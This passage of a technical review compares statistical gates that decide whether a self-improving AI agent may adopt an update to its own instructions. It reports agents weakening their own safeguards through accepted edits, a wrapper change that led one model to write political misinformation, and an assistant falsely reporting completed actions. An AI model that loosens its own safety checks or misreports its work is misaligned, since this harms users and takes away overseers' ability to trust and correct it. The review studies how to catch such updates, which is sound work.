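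Wang and colleagues compared the two gates on five sets of tasks with four models, using the same optimizer and budget. The table shows the range across the four models, and the last column shows their average gain.

| Tasks | Regression rate, greedy | Regression rate, SAGE | Average gain in final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath (advanced mathematics) | 27.5–39.4% | 0% | 15.4 points |
| OfficeQA (questions on business documents) | 38.7–45.6% | 0% | 12.8 points |
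| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 2.5–9.6% | 0–5.1% | 6.8 points |
| SearchQA (questions with search results) | 2.4–5.9% | 1.3–3.7% | 6.0 points |
| SpreadsheetBench (spreadsheet editing) | 13.5–20.2% | 0% | 2.6 points |

In Wang and colleagues' experiments with DeepSeek-V4, greedy acceptance had regression rates from 2.5% to 42.8%. Across 20 combinations of model and task set, SAGE had a lower regression rate than greedy acceptance in 19 and the same rate in one. Its final score was higher in all 20, by 8.7 points on average. Comparing the versions task by task accounted for 6.2 of those points, and the significance test added the other 2.5.

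Wang and colleagues conclude that SAGE helps most where greedy acceptance causes the most regressions. The two largest gains fit that explanation, but the rest of the table doesn't. SearchQA scores improved more than spreadsheet scores, although greedy acceptance caused far fewer regressions on SearchQA. With the model GLM-5.2, both gates had a SearchQA regression rate of 2.4%, yet SAGE's final score was 8.4 points higher, so avoided regressions can't explain that gain. It may have come from the different sequence of edits that followed once the gates' decisions differed. The tables don't report run-to-run variation, so the size of any single gain is uncertain, but higher scores in all 20 combinations are hard to attribute to chance.

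SAGE suits tasks with a clear pass or fail. If the grader gives partial credit, the win and loss counts discard the size of each change, so the gate can miss a small improvement spread over many tasks. The test's error rate also applies to a single comparison, so it no longer holds when a gate reuses the same tasks for many candidates.

### A separate limit for each safety measure

SAGE's conditions treat all items alike, so in a mixed test set, newly solved spreadsheet tasks can offset requests the agent no longer refuses. Giving each safety measure its own condition prevents this. *Enmo Safety* (Khan, Sarun Kumar K. S. and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on a safety wrapper, the instructions and filters around a chat model. A second model repeatedly revises the wrapper, and the gate accepts a revision if unsafe answers don't become more common, refusals of harmless requests rise by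 no more than 2 points, and at least one of the two rates improves.

The first clause the gate accepted had failed on its first try because a platform error lost one of the candidate's results. Both versions gave one unsafe answer, but the gate compared 1 in 89 (1.12%) with 1 in 90 (1.11%) and counted the difference as a rise. Khan and colleagues then changed the gate to compare only the items that both versions had completed, and it accepted the clause, which cut refusals of harmless requests from 33.3% to 26.7%. This fix is safe only if results go missing at random. If a candidate tends to crash on hard items, leaving them out hides its failures, so rerunning the missing items is a better rule.

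The gate later rejected a redesigned wrapper, also because of a single item. The wrapper raised the number of unsafe answers from 2 to 3 with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the two models tested. Khan and colleagues then tried it on 290 new items without reversing the decision. It did as well as the existing wrapper with Haiku. It gave no unsafe answers to the attacks with the other model, GPT-5.3-Codex, compared with 1.9% for the existing wrapper. This was only one run, but it suggests that the gate had rejected a real improvement.

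The rule also let harm through in the first round of experiments, when the gate accepted two clauses that discouraged needless refusals. Compared with no wrapper, the finished wrapper raised the success rate of harmful requests on separate test items from 0% to 2.7% with Haiku and from 1.3% to 10.7% with GPT-5.3-Codex. The overall changes weren't statistically significant, but they are plausible. Haiku had treated the clauses as permission to write political misinformation, which didn't show up on the gate's items, and the gate hadn't tested GPT-5.3-Codex at all.

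*Safe Personal RSI* (Pei, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gate for a personal health assistant that rewrites its own instructions. The gate tracks five kinds of violation, including unauthorized disclosures and false reports of completed actions, but compares only the highest of the five rates. Suppose the incumbent overshares private details in 8% of runs and makes unauthorized commitments in 1%. A candidate that does both in 8% of runs passes because the highest rate hasn't changed. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, and checking each rate separately would fix it.

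The gate also requires the candidate to be no less useful than the incumbent, which usually means an equal or higher usefulness score. One test edit encouraged the assistant to accept reasonable offers on its own. With GPT-5.6 Sol, neither version committed a violation in 140 simulated attacks, and the usefulness score was 0.949 before the edit and 0.948 after. The gate rejected all four attempts to adopt the edit, three of them for failing the usefulness requirement. A rule that forbids any measured decline will reject an equally good candidate about half the time.

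Non-inferiority testing, a method from drug trials, allows for this kind of noise. The team first sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss it would accept, such as 2 percentage points. It then calculates how large the true loss could plausibly be and accepts the candidate only if that figure is smaller than the margin. When both versions run on the same *N* items, a common approximation is

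lower bound = (*w* − ℓ) / *N* − 1.645 × √(*w* + ℓ − (*w* − ℓ)² / *N*) / *N*

The lower bound is the measured change minus an allowance for chance at the one-sided 95% level. With a 2-point margin, the candidate passes if this bound is above −2 points.

A gate can apply this test to every safety measure, but each added test raises the chance of rejecting a harmless candidate. A harmless candidate with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests has a 59% chance of passing all five. Margins suit behaviors where occasional failures are tolerable, such as refusing refunds that the rules don't allow. They are a poor fit where a failure could cause irreversible harm, because a drop of just under 2 percentage points means almost 200 more failures over 10,000 relevant requests.

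### A veto on new failures

The strictest rule rejects an update for any new safety failure. Pei and colleagues use a veto for one kind of harm, unauthorized disclosure. If an update fails a test case for it and most repeat runs confirm the failure, the gate rejects the update even if a repair then passes the same case. That seems wise, because a repair may fix only the case that exposed the problem.

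Without repeat runs, a veto mostly detects noise. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), an unchanged agent was rerun on 42 tasks it had solved at every earlier attempt and failed 25.9% of them, so a veto on those tasks would have rejected an exact copy of the agent. Safety items are usually more stable, but small amounts of noise add up across many items. If the incumbent in the running example repeats each of its 196 safe results 99% of the time, an unchanged copy has a 14% chance of repeating them all.

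*EvoMoSkill* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) solves this by counting only stable regressions. The system, which maintains a library of skills, runs each version several times on every task. A task counts as broken only if the old version solved it in every run and the new version failed it in every run. Suppose an agent solves a task half the time and the update doesn't change that. With one run per version, the task looks broken 25% of the time. With three runs each, that falls to about 1.6%.

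The drawback of counting only stable regressions is that the agent must go from passing every run of a test to failing every run. If an agent used to ask for permission in all three runs and now asks in only one, the number of stable regressions stays at zero. When the harm would be severe and irreversible, a single failure in several runs should at least delay the update until someone has read the record.

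A gate can also veto an edit based on its text. *Masked Erosion* (2026) reanalyzed 42 edits to safety instructions and had an AI judge mark the ones that weakened a safeguard. Rejecting every marked edit would have blocked 27 of the 29 that loosened the rules, including all 7 that the original gate had accepted. On 45 rewrites by a different optimizer, GEPA, the judge flagged 17, but a closer reading confirmed only 2 as weaker. The judge also passed the rewrite that did the most important damage. Checking the text is therefore useful for choosing which edits to send to a human reviewer, but it can't replace tests of what the agent does.

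### Verdicts on the running example

The candidate solves 80 ordinary tasks that the incumbent failed, but fails 50 of the 700 that the incumbent solved. On the 200 safety items, it corrects 2 of the incumbent's failures and introduces 3 new ones.

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Higher average | 730 tasks solved, up from 700 | Accept |
| Paired test, λ = 1 | *p* ≈ 0.005 | Accept |
| Flip counts, no fixed limit (AgentDevel) | 7.1% of working tasks broken | Probably reject |
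| Each loss cancels two wins (λ = 2) | 80 − 100 = −20 | Reject |
| Regression cap of 5% | 7.1% | Reject |
| No rise in unsafe results | 5 failures, up from 4 | Reject |
| Non-inferiority on safety, 2-point margin | Lower bound of about −2.3 points | Reject |
| Veto on any new safety failure | 3 new failures | Reject |

The two rules that accept the candidate treat a fix and a breakage as equally important. At the 5% level, the paired test stops accepting the candidate once λ, the weight of a breakage relative to a fix, exceeds about 1.17.

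The rejections at λ = 2 and under the 5% cap are less certain than they seem, because both rules count noise as breakage. When the unchanged incumbent ran a second time, it lost 34 of the 700 tasks, or 4.9%, which is only one task below the 5% cap. Subtracting those 34 from the candidate's 50 breakages leaves 16, or 2.3%, which is within the cap. If the rerun also gained 34 tasks by luck, about 46 of the candidate's 80 fixes were real, and its discounted gain at λ = 2 would be 46 − 32, or 14, instead of −20. Repeated runs would give better estimates, but these rough corrections could reverse both rejections.

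The results by domain give a firmer reason to reject the candidate. It lost 28 of the 150 spreadsheet tasks that the incumbent had solved, while the rerun lost only 7. After subtracting those 7, the regression rate for spreadsheets is 14%. A cap on regressions should therefore apply to each domain separately and allow for the losses that a rerun would produce.

The safety results are ambiguous. The measured change is −0.5 points and the allowance for luck is about 1.8, so the lower bound is about −2.3 points, though this approximation is crude with only five flips. The result misses a 2-point margin, but it doesn't show that the candidate is less safe, because an unchanged agent could easily break 3 items and fix 2. A gate that rejected only proven harm would let the candidate through. Non-inferiority testing instead requires evidence that the update is not worse by more than the margin,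 which is reasonable when a mistake would be hard to undo. Here the sensible next step is to rerun the 3 broken items several times and have a person read the results.

A developer can set λ by estimating how many times worse a new failure is than an old one. If users already check the tasks the agent tends to fail, they may lose 10 minutes to a familiar failure. They may lose 30 minutes to a new failure on a task they had stopped checking, which would justify λ = 3. For an agent that nobody relies on yet, λ = 1 is fine.

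One agent can also have several rules. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends stricter release rules for high-impact tools and looser ones for assistants that can only read. The gate for an agent that does both kinds of work could use SAGE for ordinary tasks, a margin for mild safety failures, and a veto for any confirmed failure involving an action the agent can't undo, such as deleting the only copy of a database.

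### Looking for side effects

All of these rules depend on the test items, and a fixed set may contain nothing close to what an update changes. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) build new tests for each lesson an agent proposes to save. The agent must state when the lesson applies, what it changes, the expected result and how to check it. Suppose the lesson is to try a customer's other card when a payment fails. One group of tests covers other failed payments, where the lesson should help. Falsification tests check whether the lesson is applied too broadly, for example to a payment that failed because the customer had blocked it. Regression tests cover tasks the agent already solves.

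The default setup has 8 tests of benefit, 16 falsification tests and 16 regression tests. To pass, a lesson has to raise the average score on the benefit tests by at least 0.03, fail no more than 5% of the falsification tests and cause no more than 0.01 of average damage on the regression tests. With so few tests, a single failure is enough to exceed either limit on harm. One falsification failure in 16 is 6.25%, and one lost regression task, scored as pass or fail, causes about 0.06 of average damage. One extra success on the benefit tests raises their average by 0.125, about four times the required gain, so a lesson can meet the benefit requirement on thin evidence.

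In one run, this gate accepted 104 of 380 lessons. It rejected another 101 that were beneficial enough but failed 22.8% of their falsification tests on average. A gate that checked only for benefit would have accepted those 101. (The accepted lessons failed 1.3% of their tests on average, so that run probably used more than 16 pass/fail tests per lesson, since one failure in 16 would exceed the 5% limit.) Without the falsification tests, harmful updates rose from 3.6% to 10.6% of those accepted, and success on WebArena fell from 39.8% to 37.4%. Replacing the gate's automatic checks with an AI judge lowered success further, to 36.7%. This approach works best where software can check the outcome, for instance by inspecting a database after the agent has acted.

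*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent's past sessions as tests. When the agent writes a new rule for itself after a failure, the gate replays up to three similar failures and up to two protected sessions that had gone well on at least some measures. The gate accepts the rule only if at least one failure improves by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and no measure on any replayed session drops by 0.05 or more.

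The gate rejected 383 rules after replay. Of these, 211 (55%) had helped with the failure that prompted them but made a protected session worse. Tayebati and colleagues take this as evidence that locally useful changes often have side effects. But some of the 211 rejections were probably due to chance, because the gate replayed each session only once and no one measured how often a second replay would give the same result. If protected sessions failed by chance as often as the solved tasks did in the memory study above, a harmless rule tested against two of them would have a 45% chance of rejection.

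Many side effects could also go undetected, since two sessions cover very little of an agent's work. Where replay isn't possible, the gate checks only whether the original failure recurs in the next three sessions, and doesn't check protected behavior. The gate had only this weaker test on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and it rejected no rules there. The absence of regression tests is a reason to keep a rule provisional.

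An acceptance rule can allow a rejected update to be revised and retested. When a useful lesson fails only in certain situations, Tang and colleagues' gate narrows the conditions under which the lesson applies and tests it once more. Removing this step lowered the success rate on WebArena from 39.8% to 37.1%.

The same step could make most of the running example's candidate acceptable. Suppose the agent applies the update only to coding and web research and keeps the old version for spreadsheets. If the results carry over, the narrower update fixes 75 tasks and breaks 22, and the agent solves 753 tasks instead of the 730 it solves with the full update. The regression rate falls to 3.1%, and the candidate passes SAGE's test even at λ = 2, with *p* at about 0.02. The gate would have to confirm this on fresh tasks, because the agent chose the restriction after seeing these results. It would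 also have to rerun the safety items, since leaving out spreadsheets may not fix the 3 that broke.

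## How much evidence to require

An agent gets extra chances to pass by luck when it narrows a rejected update and resubmits it, or when it writes twenty different updates and tests them all on the same tasks. The gate's standard of evidence therefore needs to account for how many candidates it will test.

### How lucky updates get through

Suppose an update has no real effect, so each flip is equally likely to be a fix or a breakage. If 6 results flip on a 40-task test set, the candidate scores higher than the incumbent 34% of the time, and greedy acceptance then keeps it, so the gate would accept about seven of 20 such candidates. A larger test set doesn't help reject these updates, because it only makes ties rarer. With 130 flips, as in the running example, an update with no effect scores higher 47% of the time.

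A larger task set helps reject candidates that are clearly worse. A candidate that fixes 5% of tasks and breaks 8% scores higher than the current agent about 22% of the time on 40 tasks, but less than 1% of the time on 1,000.

A significance test limits the chance of accepting any one useless update, but the chance of accepting at least one grows with the number tested. If a gate tests 20 useless updates independently at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

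Reusing the same data is another problem, because the agent can adapt its proposals to it. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) reports a test in which eleven language models analyzed experiments that contained no real effect. After ten rounds of trying different statistical adjustments and seeing each result, the models found a "significant" effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments, instead of the expected 5%. When they had to fix each adjustment before the next batch of data arrived, the rate was 5.4% to 7.9%. This protection depended on choosing before seeing the data, since picking the most significant of those same adjustments afterward brought the rate back to between 8.8% and 12.1%.

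### From proof to certificate

The strictest standard of evidence is a proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program starts with axioms about its hardware, its own code, its environment and the utility it should maximize. It then searches for a rewrite and a proof that making it now gives higher expected utility than keeping the current code and continuing to search. The proof therefore also has to show that waiting for a better rewrite isn't worth it.

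If the axioms are true, requiring proof that an update is an improvement never lets in a bad update, but it rejects many good ones. Schmidhuber notes that his Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it lacks the time. For an agent built on a language model, that would be nearly every improvement, because nobody can write axioms that imply a new sentence in a prompt will help with next month's tasks. Randomness isn't the obstacle, since the axioms can describe probabilities.

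Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical certificate, a test result that a useless update would rarely produce. They also set an error budget for the whole run, written δ, which is the largest acceptable probability that the gate ever accepts an update that is no improvement. Each attempt has four steps:

1. The system freezes the candidate, the incumbent and the scoring rule.
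2. It reserves part of the error budget before drawing any test data.
3. It runs both versions on newly drawn tasks and accepts the candidate only if the result is significant at the reserved level.
4. It counts that part of the budget as spent, whether or not the candidate passed.

One way to divide the budget δ is to test attempt *k* at the level δ / [*k*(*k* + 1)]. Since 1 / [*k*(*k* + 1)] equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), the levels of the first *K* attempts add up to δ × [1 − 1/(*K* + 1)], which is always less than δ. The chance of at least one false acceptance can't exceed the sum of each attempt's chance, so it stays below δ however many attempts there are. With a budget of 5%, the level is 2.5% for the first attempt, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth.

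Later candidates therefore need much stronger evidence. If a candidate truly fixes 8% of tasks and breaks 5%, as in the running example, a paired test needs about 1,100 tasks to have an 80% chance of accepting it at the first attempt's significance level, and about 2,500 at the tenth's. If every test has the same number of pass/fail tasks, the required level eventually becomes so strict that even a perfect result can't meet it, and the agent stops improving. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* that self-improvement has a ceiling, which depends on the costs of verification and evaluation.

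Wu and colleagues tested their gate on a program that computes integrals and adjusts its own precision setting, simulating 2,000 runs of 40 proposals each. In 76.5% of runs, a gate that relied on a quick eight-task screen accepted at least one change that was not an improvement. The gate with the error budget never accepted such a change and reached a final success rate of 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for the quick screen, but it needed 8.9 times as many evaluations. A gate that tested every candidate at a flat 5% level, with no error budget for the run, did just as well with slightly fewer evaluations, so the improvement here came from testing candidates properly rather than from the budget.

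The budget made more difference in a noisier simulation, where it cut the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. But nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of updates with no effect, and the gate also missed more real improvements. Final performance was lower than with the flat 5% level in all four versions of the simulation.

Wu and colleagues also ran the full procedure on an image classifier. The gate accepted one candidate, which improved accuracy by 11.9 points. The next candidate had gained 0.4 points on the development images, but in 25,000 fresh draws it fixed 401 results and broke 405, so the gate rejected it. A final check on other images estimated its true gain at about 0.04 points.

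### Evidence as a bet

A test of fixed size runs more tasks than necessary on candidates that are obviously good or bad. But an evaluator can't check an ordinary significance test after every task and stop when the result looks good, because each check adds another chance of a false positive. An anytime-valid test keeps the false positive rate below a chosen limit no matter when the evaluator stops.

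ZayxShawn built such a test into PACE. The gate runs both versions on the same tasks and ignores every task on which they agree. It starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and, before each disagreement, bets half of its current wealth that the result will be a fix, meaning that only the new version passes. A fix multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a breakage, where only the old version passes, multiplies it by 0.5. The gate accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20 and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

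Eight fixes in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6, while seven give only 17.1. After one breakage the gate requires ten fixes, because nine leave the wealth at 19.2. It requires eleven fixes after two breakages and thirteen after three.

The threshold of 20 comes from the chosen error rate, since 1 / 0.05 = 20. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, a flip is at least as likely to be a breakage as a fix. A bet that multiplies the wealth by 1.5 for a fix and 0.5 for a breakage then doesn't increase it on average. The average wealth over many useless candidates therefore can't exceed 1, no matter when the gate stops. At most 5% of them can reach 20, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 0.05 × 20 = 1. This result, known as Ville's inequality, holds for any stopping rule, so the gate can stop as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

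The guarantee covers one candidate at a time. If an agent proposes 100 useless updates, the gate may accept up to five on average. The argument also assumes the bets are fair, which may not be true if the agent wrote the candidate after studying its failures on the same tasks. ZayxShawn acknowledges both limits and relies on experiments to show that reusing tasks does little damage in practice.

The result also depends on the size of the bet. When the gate always bets half its wealth, the wealth tends to grow only if more than 63% of flips are fixes. In the running example, 80 of the 130 flips (just under 62%) are fixes, so the wealth would end at about 0.11. PACE would reject the candidate unless enough fixes happened to come early for the wealth to reach 20, even though SAGE's paired test gives a *p*-value of about 0.005 for the same counts.

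With bets of one fifth, the wealth would end at about 31 and the gate would accept. But the evaluator must choose the bet before seeing the results. Wu and colleagues hedge by splitting the starting wealth among four bet sizes. Here the combined wealth would end at about 11, still short of the 20 needed to accept. PACE's default bet suits large, obvious improvements.

ZayxShawn mostly tested large improvements. The agents were small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) that edited their own prompts. The gate used 40 test problems, and an audit checked its decisions on 120 others. In the first experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so removing it was a huge improvement. Greedy acceptance made 3.0 to 3.4 changes per run, and 30% to 42% of those changes showed no improvement in the audit. PACE accepted only the removal of the harmful instruction.

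With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, PACE and greedy acceptance both gained 57 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance 54, but the greedy results varied so much that the difference could be luck. PACE also needed about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early. When the planted instruction did less damage, PACE gained 14 points and greedy acceptance 18.

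Another experiment had no planted improvement to find, and the models answered with some randomness. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, 72% to 100% of them useless or harmful according to the audit, and the smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points. PACE made fewer than one change per run, and accuracy stayed about where it started. An ordinary paired test of fixed size did about as well as PACE in both experiments, so they are good evidence for testing candidates statistically but weak evidence for using PACE in particular.

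### The winner's curse

Avoiding useless updates doesn't guarantee a better agent at the end of the run. Hu and Tang (2026) tested this directly in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* and got a much less encouraging result.

The winner's curse is the tendency of the best-scoring option to owe part of its score to luck. Suppose an agent writes four equally good versions of its instructions and scores them on 16 items. With noise in the middle of the range Hu and Tang measured, luck alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 5.6 points. The best of four scores lies about one standard deviation above the average, so the winner seems almost 6 points better than it is. With 256 items, the overstatement falls to about 1.4 points. The overstatement can accumulate when the same items are reused for many rounds.

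In Hu and Tang's main study, Qwen2.5 models rewrote their own instructions for 20 rounds, with four rewrites per round. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers (Banking77) and solving GSM8K math problems. The researchers fixed their hypotheses in advance, ran each setup eight times and measured true progress on 600 items the loop never used. The final score of the greedy loops overstated accuracy on the unused items by 13 to 20 points with 16 test items and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

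The table shows the true gains, in points.

| Task and model size | Greedy, 16 items | Paired test at 5%, 16 items | Select, then confirm, 16 items | Calibrated threshold, 16 items | Greedy, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7B | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 | 3.1 |
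| Average | 7.2 | 2.0 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 11.8 |

"Select, then confirm" picks the best rewrite on half the items and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half. The calibrated threshold uses a pilot run to estimate how good a typical rewrite is and accepts a candidate only if its estimated true gain is positive. None of these rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. Using more items helped a great deal on TREC, where it took 16 times as much evaluation, but had no clear effect on the other tasks.

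The overstatement also occurred with a newer model and a more sophisticated optimizer. When Qwen3.5-4B started from good instructions, greedy loops with 16 items reported average gains of 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the true changes were −1.5 and +0.2. GEPA, a widely used prompt optimizer, reported 25-point gains on both tasks from a strong starting prompt and 16 validation items, but the true gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

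### Why the two studies disagree

Hu and Tang agree with ZayxShawn that greedy acceptance makes many mistakes. In Hu and Tang's main study with 16 items, 19 of the 69 updates that greedy loops accepted lowered accuracy on the unused items. They disagree with ZayxShawn about how much those mistakes matter, partly because their gates had different kinds of updates to choose from. ZayxShawn's agents had either one enormous improvement available, which any reasonable test would detect, or almost nothing to gain. On TREC, Hu and Tang's agents could make several moderate improvements. A strict test on 16 items missed most of them, and missing them did more harm than the test prevented.

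Hu and Tang tested PACE only on single decisions with fresh items, not in their main whole-run comparison. With 16 items, greedy acceptance lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, while PACE raised it by 0.02, mostly by accepting almost nothing. With 128 items, greedy acceptance gained 0.50 points per decision and PACE gained 0.43. Hu and Tang also ran a few whole runs with a betting test that adjusts its bets as results come in. On TREC with the smaller model and 16 items, this test accepted nothing in three runs, while greedy acceptance gained 15.8 points. With 64 items, the betting test gained 16.0 points and greedy acceptance gained 17.8. On Banking77, where most rewrites did harm, accepting nothing was the better choice.

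Greedy acceptance may also be more cautious than it seems when the loop stores the incumbent's score. An incumbent that scored well by luck keeps its inflated score, so a later candidate has to be similarly lucky or much better to replace it. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. When they drew new test items every round, which removes this effect, the loop accepted twice as many updates but gained 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This is weak evidence because they did only three runs of each kind. ZayxShawn's agents answered with randomness, so if the loop reran the incumbent each round, the incumbent would get a new score and lose this protection. That would help explain why greedy acceptance made so many changes there.

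These results suggest choosing the acceptance rule based on how small a gain the test set can detect. With only 16 items, a strict test mostly blocks progress, and adding items helps more than improving the rule. Once the set is large enough to detect the gains that matter, a statistical test blocks much less progress and still rejects useless changes.

A developer should also keep a separate audit set that is not used for selection. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 audit items, which took a tenth as many evaluations as a 16-item loop uses for selection. The audit removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. An error of 5.7 points is still too large to confirm a small gain, which takes several hundred items. The same bias returns if the developer starts using the audit score to choose between versions.

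### Limiting errors over a whole run

An error budget like that of Wu and colleagues limits the chance of making even one mistake. A more lenient goal is to limit the share of accepted updates that are mistakes. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) does this with a gate called TRUST, which counts an update as a mistake only if it lowers the true score by at least a chosen tolerance. In the main experiments, the tolerance was 10 points and the limit on the expected share of mistakes was 30%.

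Like PACE, TRUST uses bets, but it changes the threshold as the run proceeds. By default, it spreads its 30% budget evenly over 30 rounds, or 1% per round. It multiplies that figure by one more than the number of updates accepted so far, up to a cap. The level therefore rises from 1% before the first acceptance to 5% after four, which lowers the wealth a candidate needs from 100 to 20. The rule can become more lenient because one more mistake raises the overall share of mistakes less when the gate has already accepted several updates. A language model can also assign more of the budget to candidates that look promising. Its mistakes don't invalidate the guarantee, because it decides before the test begins.

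Gao, Qi and Cui compared five gates on two question-answering tasks and one programming task, with two models and five runs of each combination. Each gate had 200 validation examples. The table averages their results over the six combinations of task and model.

| Gate | Final gain | Accepted updates that were no improvement | Real improvements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | 23.6 points | 45.6% | 51% |
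| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% | 8% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 points | 0% | 0.6% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0 points | 0% | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% | 14% |

TRUST finished ahead of greedy acceptance in four of the six combinations and behind in two. The final gains were close, as Hu and Tang's results would suggest, but performance was much steadier during runs with TRUST. The largest drop during a run averaged 5.0 points with greedy acceptance and 0.05 with TRUST. Such drops matter if people use the agent while it is updating itself.

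The poor results of the two Statistical Gödel Machine gates are partly due to the tests they used. The Hoeffding test makes very few assumptions about the scores, and on 200 tasks it accepts only measured gains above 17 points, even at the full 5% level. The paired tests in the revised version of Wu and colleagues' paper need much less data.

TRUST's guarantee is also weaker than its results. It permits three updates in ten to lose 10 points or more, and it doesn't count a 9-point loss as a mistake, though such losses can add up over many updates. The guarantee also depends on an assumed limit on how much reusing examples inflates an unacceptable candidate's score on average. The main experiments set this limit at 2 points. Gao, Qi and Cui have no method for finding the right figure from data, and the choice has a large effect. In one setting, the share of accepted updates that brought no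 improvement was 23% without any correction, 10% with the default and zero with a correction three times as large.

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) describes another way to use the bets. The wealth at the end of each test can go into standard procedures that limit the share of false acceptances, even when the tests depend on one another. The method also suits an agent that updates its own evaluator, because the automatic judge can change during a test as long as its prediction for each item is fixed before the system draws that item.

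These guarantees are harder to establish when the agent's updates also change the work it receives. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) combines an anytime-valid test, an error level that shrinks with each edit, and a correction for the change the edit causes. If the evidence is insufficient, the gate keeps the current version. Sengupta says that nobody has proved the combination safe for an agent that generates its own data and proposals, and that the gate may refuse updates indefinitely. The gate was also too slow to use in the main coding experiments.

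### Evidence that an update does no harm

When there is too little data to tell whether an update improves or harms the agent, a gate that requires proof of improvement will reject it, while a gate that rejects only proven harm will accept it.

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) shows how much a gate's decisions can depend on the evidence it requires. In a simulation, a candidate was 8 points better on 31 groups of items and 2.2 points worse on one, just beyond a 2-point margin. A gate that rejected only statistically proven harm released the candidate in 99.7% of trials, because the 512 items in each group were too few to prove such a small loss. A gate that required proof of non-inferiority in every group released it in 2.6% of trials.

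The non-inferiority gate can test every group at the ordinary 5% level. A harmful candidate has to pass the test for the group it harms, so adding groups doesn't make a false acceptance more likely. False rejections do become more likely, and by a rough calculation, a candidate that was truly 1 point better in all 32 groups would pass every test only about a quarter of the time.

The groups must also include the kinds of harm that matter. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) considers agents that test hypotheses on data. An update that seems to improve such an agent may also make it report more effects that don't exist, which a gate that tests only for improvement can miss.

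The sample size for non-inferiority depends on the margin and on how often results flip. In the running example, 5 of the 200 safety items flipped, or 2.5%. If the candidate is truly no less safe, the number of items needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

6.2 × flip rate / margin²

A 2-point margin requires about 390 items, roughly twice as many as the set contains, and a half-point margin requires about 6,200. Proving that an update does almost no harm can therefore take more data than proving that it helps.

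### Sample sizes for rare harms

For severe harms, the evaluator usually wants to know how often the candidate fails, whatever the incumbent did. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × log(1 − *p*) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, log(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3 / *n*.

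| Independent tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A perfect score on the 200 safety items would still be consistent with 15 failures in every 1,000 such requests. One failure in *n* items raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7 / *n*, and three raise it to about 7.8 / *n*. The same arithmetic applies to gates. Wu and colleagues observed no false acceptances in 2,000 runs and, with a slightly more cautious formula, put the upper bound on the false acceptance rate at 0.19%.

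For a rare situation, such as a cleanup that would delete the only copy of a database, the evaluator has to write the tests deliberately. If the agent passes 3,000 of them without a failure, the plausible failure rate is at most 0.1% per encounter. At one encounter a week, that is at most about one deleted database every 19 years.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the situations the agent will meet. If the evaluator writes 30 database scenarios and the agent passes each one 100 times, the 3,000 passes show that the agent is reliable in those 30 scenarios. For a new scenario, the evidence is closer to 30 tests than to 3,000, and the bound on the failure rate is about 10%.

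## Decline across many accepted updates

An agent can get worse even if the gate applies its rule correctly to every update. Each decision covers only one update, so a loss that seems tolerable once can recur in later updates and add up. The agent can also lose its backup safeguards one at a time while its test scores, including its safety scores, barely change.

### Bio-creep

Drug regulators faced the problem of repeated small losses long before self-updating agents existed. A new drug can be approved by passing a non-inferiority test, which checks that it is not much worse than an existing drug. If each new drug is compared only with the last one approved, drugs can get steadily worse even though every trial succeeds, an effect statisticians call bio-creep. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) argue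 that the risk is greater for medical software because companies can change software much faster and more easily than drugs.

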